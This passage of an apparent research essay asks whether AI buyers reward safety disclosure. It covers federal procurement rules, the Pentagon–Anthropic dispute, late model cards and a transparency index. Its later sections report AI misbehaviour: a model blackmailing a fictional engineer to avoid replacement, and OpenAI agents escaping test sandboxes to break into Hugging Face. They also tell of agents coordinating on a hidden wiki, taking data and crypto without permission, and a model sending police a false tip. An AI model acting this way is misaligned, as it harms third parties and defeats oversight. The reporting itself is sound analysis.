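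The wording of these surveys can also be misleading. A manager who ticks "security" as a reason for choosing a supplier may be thinking about leaked files rather than whether the model deceives its users. To learn whether system cards matter, researchers would have to list data security and model safety separately and ask which documents buyers had read before signing.

### The White House memorandum

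The US government is a more informative buyer because it publishes many of its purchasing rules. One of them explicitly links documentation to trust. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies what to require when they buy a large language model. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, and issued the memorandum on December 11, 2025.

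The memorandum implements an executive order against what President Trump called "woke AI". It requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. To check this, agencies "must request" four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the model
- "model, system, and/or data cards"
- resources such as tutorials that help people use the model properly
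- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

Agencies should also identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Some kind of card is therefore close to a condition of sale, but a frontier safety report is not. The "and/or" seems to let a vendor provide only one type, and Vought notes that few vendors produce all three. He says cards often include risks, safeguards and test scores, but he sets no minimum content or passing score.

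An agency planning a riskier use can ask for more information, including how the developer trained the model, what the model's filters block, and the results of the developer's own tests for political bias. The memorandum mentions red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, only as a way to catch biased output. It does not require officials to read anything about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

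The request for a card still matters for the unraveling argument because a purchasing officer with a checklist, unlike most consumers, will notice if the card is missing. But this kind of checklist encourages developers to publish something and gives them little reason to publish anything detailed or unflattering. It may also help explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses tend to disclose more.

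A published card is also convenient for agencies that buy through a reseller. Vought acknowledges that what these agencies can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, but a reseller can pass on a published card without asking the developer.

The rules have some large gaps. They don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them for those systems when practicable. Agencies also don't have to apply them to models they get under a free, open-source license. The memorandum expires after two years unless the White House extends it.

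### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting staff, turned the memorandum into a contract clause. Contractors must document each system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and known risks. The only card the clause names is a "data card or equivalent", which covers data handling, privacy and security. If a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment or stop using parts of the system.

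Some of the department's requirements go beyond the memorandum. Staff must assess a system's likely effects before inviting bids, and test it for accuracy, bias, security flaws and robustness before putting it into use. On request, contractors must describe their red teaming, not only red teaming for political bias. They must also give advance written notice of changes likely to affect the model's safety. But the letter doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

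The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, took a different approach in a new AI contract clause, effective October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" after commenters complained. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to produce a factual and objective model. The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use at any time.

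In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the law firm Wiley describes the clause as aimed at safeguarding government data. The insurer's questionnaire was also mostly about protecting data. Contractors must provide documentation and technical help when compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model. This support comes closer than a system card to answering a buyer's questions about its own configuration.

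The clause is less demanding about timing than the Energy Department's rule, which would give an agency advance notice of a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. Under the clause, contractors have seven days to report such a change, so an agency could apparently use the weaker model for a week before learning of it.

In *GSA and NIST Partner to Boost AI Evaluation Science in Federal Procurement*, GSA also announced that it would work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on consistent ways to evaluate models before agencies use them. If this succeeds, agencies will depend less on what developers report about themselves.

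### Getting in and getting chosen

A card can get a vendor through the first check without helping it beat a rival that also has one. A better card can help win a federal contract only if the agency scores it. A footnote in Vought's memorandum allows this if the agency includes suitable criteria when it invites bids. The Department of Energy tells its staff to include criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability", so a careful developer could gain points there. When the Department of the Treasury sought information in early 2026 for a direct purchase from frontier developers, it instead wanted an approach that "maximizes flexibility, speed, and adaptability".

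Low prices make it even harder to argue that safety documents win sales. In 2025, according to FedScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered models to agencies for $1 a year, while Microsoft, Meta and Google charged less than a dollar. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered its Grok models for $0.42 per organization. At these prices, an agency can take several models and see which its staff prefer, so a supplier needs little more than to be on the list, at least until the discounts end.

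The Grok deal also offers limited evidence on whether doubts about safety keep a supplier out. According to FedScoop, two sources told Wired they believed an earlier deal had collapsed because of the chatbot's output. GSA said it applied the same scrutiny to every company, and it announced the $0.42 agreement in September 2025. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, later argued that a system without "robust, publicly verifiable safety testing" fails the administration's own purchasing standards. The agreement came before Vought's memorandum, so it didn't break the new rules. But safety concerns seem to have delayed the sale at most, and they were about Grok's behavior rather than a missing document.

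So disclosure mostly makes a supplier eligible to compete. It might decide a close contest if the buyer scores it, but no published federal award shows that a better system card decided the outcome.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract from July 2025 but lost its place as a supplier in a dispute over how the military could use its model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused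 on February 26.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, backed Trump in a statement, saying that building AI for the government "demands alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls". By trust, Forst seems to mean confidence that a supplier won't restrict what its customer does, which a report on the model's safety can't provide.

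Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The law firm says the judges accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger.

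The two rulings concern separate designations, so one designation can be unlawful while the other stands, but Anthropic argues that the rulings conflict. On October 13, it petitioned the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic argues in the petition that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

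The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases are fairly weak evidence for his prediction because they don't show how often the court left similar rulings alone.

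No part of the dispute depended on a system card. The closest thing to a safety document was the list of prohibited uses, and an acceptable use policy is the first item that Vought told civilian agencies to request. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's limits and objected to them, so better disclosure couldn't have saved the contract.

### Demand for Claude during the dispute

The public reaction might have made up for some of the lost business. Epoch AI found a small rise in weekly use of Claude in March and April 2026, but all of its surveys came after Anthropic's refusal on February 26, so we can't tell whether use jumped in response or was already rising.

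The effect on business customers is even less clear. The designation gave defense contractors a strong reason to leave. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, although the restrictions concern Pentagon work. Other companies may have chosen Anthropic because they admired the refusal or because they wanted a good coding model. Menlo had already put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in mid-2025, so a strong position in 2026 wouldn't show that the dispute had won it customers.

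Anyone who did switch to Claude because of the dispute was responding to a public stand. In signaling theory, the refusal was more credible than a statement of principles because it put a $200 million contract at risk. But it was a signal about how Anthropic would treat a powerful customer, and it gave no information about whether Claude makes things up or resists hidden instructions.

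## Developers that published late, little or nothing

Three frontier developers released models without a safety report in 2025. If customers punish developers for not publishing, these three should have lost some customers. The missing documents were model cards and system cards, so these cases are closer to the question than most of the experiments, though much less controlled.

| Model | Public release (2025) | First safety report | Developer's explanation |
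|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | "Experimental" release |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | No reply to Fortune |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the world's best AI model "by many accounts and benchmarks" and noted that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety". Anyone could use the model for free from the first day.

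In the White House commitments of July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists similar promises to the G7 countries in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On April 2, Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". This is a poor reason, because calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous when anyone can use it.

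The card Google published on April 16 was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes a thread on X in which he argued that the missing test results suggested Google either hadn't finished its safety testing or now withheld results until a model's full release. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole model family was generally available, and a longer report appeared in late June.

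The card didn't mention outside testers until April 28, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. On August 29, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that the lawmakers asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, name its testers, and count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. When Fortune asked in April whether the institute had tested the model, the company did not answer.

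### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Two days later, OpenAI published a safety report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many tests.

OpenAI's argument is better than Google's, because if a developer's strongest model is safe enough to release, a weaker one probably is too. But that depends on the two models having similar safeguards, which a system card would show. OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had found some risks to be below the company's limit. As Kahn and Nolan pointed out, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

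At least one customer noticed the missing report. Reece (2025), a blogger who pays for OpenAI's products, called its absence "a little concerning", but he didn't want to overreact and didn't mention leaving.

OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May. At the same time, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, it promised to publish internal safety results more often and launched its Safety Evaluations Hub. In November it published the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), although GPT-5.1 was only an update to GPT-5 with largely the same safeguards. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, but it did document at least one later release that it could have called minor.

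### Grok 4

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, and it had published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no answer when she asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results.

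Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release "reckless", and Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes an OpenAI researcher, Barak, making a similar complaint. Both work for xAI's competitors, which is a reason to discount their wording, but they were right that the documents were missing. Willison (2025), the programmer who had recommended the Claude 4 card, had no such stake. His post was mainly about a bigger problem, an earlier version of Grok that had just praised Adolf Hitler. He wrote that mistakes like that "do not build developer trust!" and mentioned the missing card at the end.

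This makes Grok 4 a bad test of whether customers leave when a developer doesn't publish a system card. If xAI lost users that July, Grok's praise for Hitler is a much more likely reason than the missing system card.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the release. xAI published a risk framework at about the same time, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* attacked it for setting a very low bar. To meet xAI's standard on misalignment, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which the critic thought had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

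xAI has kept publishing cards since then. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) came out in September, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April. The last two reuse the same test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, which helps readers compare versions. But the test questions are internal to xAI, so outsiders can't check the scores.

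Some buyers could get a warning from Microsoft, which sells Grok 4 to its cloud customers. Its listing, *Grok 4*, reports that Microsoft's own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it sells and more likely to produce harmful content.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Three releases are a small sample. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 companies. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, and the index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its flagship model. Of these, 34 concern how the company built the model, including its data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it and what rules apply.

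The researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report, and seven agreed. For six others, the researchers wrote the reports from public documents. Two researchers then scored each answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Before the scores became final, companies could correct mistakes or disclose more.

The index covers much more than safety. Only ten of its points are for describing and testing the model's risks and built-in safeguards, so the table shows these separately.

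| Company | Total (of 100) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | Both |
| Google | 41 | 3 | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Both |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | Both |
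| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Both |

OpenAI scores much better on the ten safety points than on the total, where it loses many points for disclosing almost nothing about its training data. The scores for OpenAI, xAI and Google are for o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5, so they don't reflect the missing cards for GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the safety point for publishing risk results at the model's release.

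The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, mostly because the set of companies changed. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The 2025 edition also had harder questions, with only nine of the 100 unchanged. Some companies did become more secretive, though. Meta lost 29 points and published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Mistral lost 37.

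The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is still the latest on the index's website. It is a year old and doesn't cover anything companies have published since.

### Selling to businesses

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This fits what purchasing departments ask for, and IBM advertises its models with the phrase "enterprise-grade trust".

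But all four business-focused companies had volunteered to fill in a report, and companies that do so tend to score about twice as high as those that don't. This can't explain the whole gap, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also filled in reports and averaged only 36. The bigger worry is that the average for business-focused companies covers only the willing ones. One company declined because it thought this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, and the researchers left it out of the index.

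IBM may also have had less to lose by disclosing enough to score 95. It put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million, far less than frontier models cost, and competitors would presumably learn less of value from its training methods than from OpenAI's.

### Scores and use

No company in the index publishes detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model, so comparing transparency with use requires survey data. Among the three most popular assistants in Zou's survey of American users, those from developers with lower transparency scores had more users. OpenAI scored 35 on the index and was the main choice of 58% of users, Google scored 41 and had 25%, and Anthropic scored 46 and had 7%. All other assistants shared about 10%.

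The evidence doesn't show that secrecy attracts customers. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among businesses, the reverse of their order among consumers. On the ten safety points alone, OpenAI and Anthropic tie at seven, despite a huge difference in consumer use. IBM scored 95 but couldn't have won any of these consumers, because it doesn't offer them a chatbot app.

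Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to assess. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, yet Wan and colleagues count them among the most influential open developers. A survey of American chatbot users misses most of that influence, because other companies can run the models on their own servers. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of it.

Capability and price could explain much of the demand for open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a standard index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the figures came from an outside testing firm and published prices. A company that can download a model can also test it, which makes the developer's own report less important.

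Distribution also affects how many people use a model. In the same month that Google faced questions about its missing card, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students. Many of them would have started using it regardless of what Google published.

We can't learn much about the effect of the missing card from whether use of Gemini rose or fell in spring 2025, because many people considered the model released without it the best in the world. Still, any damage to Google's reputation doesn't seem to have lasted. In Morning Consult's polling, net trust in Gemini rose over the following year, though it might have risen further if Google had published the card on time.

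A better test would measure use around the day a late card appeared rather than the day of the release. xAI published its card six weeks after Grok 4 came out, when the launch excitement had faded. If customers had been holding back because of the missing card, use of Grok should have risen relative to other chatbots around August 20. xAI has the daily figures to check this but hasn't published them.

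### Why large developers end up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and scored between 31 and 46 out of 100. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

The second half of this argument is convincing. The White House purchasing memorandum creates much the same incentive. Developers also seem to know which numbers customers want. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk results on release. The researchers point out that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the developer.

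The idea that large developers are trying to avoid the bottom of the ranking has less support. xAI is also a frontier developer, and it tied for last place. Meta's score fell by almost half. Copyright lawsuits may discourage all five companies from describing their training data, while large policy teams may help them all earn points for usage rules. Together, these would put the companies in the middle even if none of them cared about the ranking.

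Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, puts more weight on each company's own priorities than on industry-wide incentives. The two explanations are compatible. If customers do little to reward openness or punish secrecy, managers can decide for themselves how open to be, and IBM's managers evidently chose differently from xAI's.

### Pressure from critics

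Developers may publish in response to journalists, researchers and lawmakers, even if doing so never affects sales. The index provides some of the best evidence for this. In 2024, participating companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 points each. In 2025, average scores rose by almost 10 points between the first draft and the final version, partly because companies disclosed more after seeing their initial scores.

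The Gemini case also suggests that criticism can prompt disclosure. Google had already said that a card was coming, so the critics may only have hurried it along. But its first card left out external testing, and Google added a mention within two weeks of the complaints. It then confirmed the British institute's involvement on the day the lawmakers' letter came out. Google had already said in May, in *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post that covered a stronger version called Deep Think, that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations". By then it had evidently come to think that safety testing belonged in an announcement.

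xAI's change was the largest, from no cards at all to a series of them, but critics can't take all the credit. European rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, less than three weeks before the Grok 4 card, and xAI (2025) presents its later safety framework as complying with a California law.

Critics have had more success getting developers to publish something than getting them to publish what the critics asked for. PauseAI found that none of Google's technical reports through June named the outside testers, and OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. Companies can also stop cooperating. Of the companies the index team contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

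## Developers that reported their own models' misbehaviour

Developers have voluntarily published some very damaging documents about their own models, though critics can also shame a developer into publishing a missing system card. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that a model had attempted blackmail in a test, and in April 2026 that another model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had interfered with other organizations' computer systems.

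The first two reports were system cards, and the later ones were incident reports, which describe what a model did to real systems. In each case, people could be reacting to the misbehaviour or to the way the developer disclosed it. Sales figures, for example, don't show whether a customer left because AI agents broke into a company or because the developer kept quiet about it.

### The blackmail test

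In one test described in its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that another AI system would soon replace it, and others revealing that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 84% of test runs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. Axios noted in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) that the model tried other approaches first.

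The 84% figure does not measure how often Claude would misbehave in a real business, because Anthropic designed the scenario to give the model both a motive and a means to do so. The engineer was fictional, and nobody was harmed.

The coverage was mostly about the blackmail, with little about Anthropic's decision to publish it. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline. Quartz quoted Anthropic's admission that testers could push every version they tried into acting "inappropriately" to protect itself. Fortune (2025) reported that early versions had also complied with dangerous requests when given harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic later reduced. This may matter more for public safety, but neither PC Gamer nor Axios mentioned it in the headline. Willison was unusual in reviewing the document itself, and called Anthropic's cards "always worth a look".

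Customers don't seem to have minded much. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025. That rules out a mass loss of customers, but it doesn't show that candour helped, because the card came with a better model. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of technology chiefs at large companies by the investment firm a16z, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. a16z credits those models for Anthropic's gains, and it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic because it has a stake in OpenAI, a rival.

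In later research described by Anthropic, frontier models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Readers of the 2025 headlines therefore couldn't safely conclude that Claude was worse than a model whose developer had never run such a test.

Anthropic eventually had some good news to report from the test too. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now blames the threats on online text that portrays AI as evil, and says newer models no longer behave this way. This explanation suits Anthropic because it puts part of the blame on other people's writing. But the company could hardly have taken credit for fixing the behaviour without admitting that its models had shown it.

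### A model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

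Only a small group of partners could use the model, under a program called Project Glasswing, which was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. The website mythos.one lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners, and reports that more than 40 other organizations took part and that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits.

*Overview*, an online summary by hugobowne, explains that the card described Mythos Preview as both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one with the greatest risk from misalignment. Its rate of destructive actions in tests was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. That is about 31 times lower, but the expected harm would still be greater if each destructive action by the more capable model did more than 31 times as much damage.

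JPMorganChase's place on the list shows that at least one large bank responded to the warning by getting access to the model. This doesn't necessarily mean the bank trusts Anthropic, because any bank has good reason to find flaws in its software before criminals do. The US government's purchases are even weaker evidence about trust, because it was already dropping Anthropic's products over the Pentagon dispute.

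Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Other critics suspected a publicity stunt.

### Incidents on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said it hadn't affected OpenAI customers' data.

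The break-in caused alarm, and California later sued OpenAI over it, but people responded to the disclosure mostly by demanding more information. Within three days, other AI executives wanted to know how the attack had happened, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26, alongside one by outside investigators. Part of Forlini's article on the reports, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covered what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

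Many of the complaints in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) are clearly about either the event or OpenAI's disclosure of it. The first kind includes asking why OpenAI didn't stop the tests when it found its agents using an unauthorized message board, and the second includes asking why it limited what the outside investigators could study.

In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called the talk of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem.

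OpenAI then got into trouble for not disclosing an episode. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had never told the public and promised disclosure rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

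OpenAI published the rules on September 16 and disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also reports a new process for raising such problems internally. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". But *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the rules are voluntary. OpenAI can therefore still keep cases to itself.

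By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers hadn't given it. Earlier in October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that more cases were coming but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

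On July 30, in its first report of this kind, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow, and said they were unlikely to happen in ordinary use.

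On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered a wider range of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

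### Late notice

Two of these incidents did little direct harm but still angered officials, so they offer some evidence on how much the delay itself matters.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age, reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The response mixes anger about the breach with anger about the delay. OpenAI still faced talk of new regulation even though it had admitted the breach.

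On July 18, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reported no sign that it had diverted police resources, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". One headline the public saw was *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

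CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Mitchell reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so at most 19 days passed between discovery and notice. Most of the delay came from poor monitoring, and being more willing to confess couldn't have shortened that part.

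OpenAI was also slow to notice misbehaviour. It learned of three of the four June incidents only in August or September. A promise to report misbehaviour promptly is much less useful if the developer takes months to notice it.

Late notice can also do practical damage. An agency that learns of a breach three months afterwards may have been exposed all that time, when notice within a day would have let it check its records and fix the vulnerability. Once people learn that a developer delayed reporting one incident, or missed it, they have reason to wonder about others.

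### What customers did

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks spending, publishes data on which AI companies its American business customers pay. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) gives figures for May and July, based on more than 70,000 organizations. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figures and the changes since September.

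| Share of businesses paying | May | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39% | about 40% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic | 41% | almost 44% | 43.7% | 44.8% |

Neither company obviously lost business after its disclosures. In August, weeks after the Hugging Face news, OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, thought developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while the cost of Anthropic's Fable model and the company's data storage rules put customers off. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days. Data handling seems to have mattered more to customers than how the models had behaved in tests.

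But some loss of trust could be missing from the table. The two October shares add up to 85.4%, while only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses paid both companies. A worried customer could move sensitive work from one supplier to the other and still count as paying both. Ramp's data also leave out large companies that manage their expenses elsewhere.

Polls don't isolate the disclosures' effect on trust either. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36% between August 2025 and May 2026, so trust was falling before the July incidents. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of respondents to the Bentley-Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but the question wasn't about any particular developer.

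Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a national poll that ran from July 5 to August 1. OpenAI's admission came during the poll, on July 21. Comparing answers from before and after that date would give a rough estimate of the effect of the news, although people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late. The comparison wouldn't separate the effect of the break-in from that of OpenAI's admission, because most people heard about both at once.

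After OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon, 700,000 users pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to *What Happened to OpenAI and Claude This Week*, a blog post by the vendor Beam AI. The source is weak, and users who pledged to cancel may not have done so. But there is no report of a similar campaign over the 19 cases, perhaps because users saw the deal as a deliberate choice and the incidents as accidents.

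### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI's revenue is the evidence most easily read as a sign of a penalty. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

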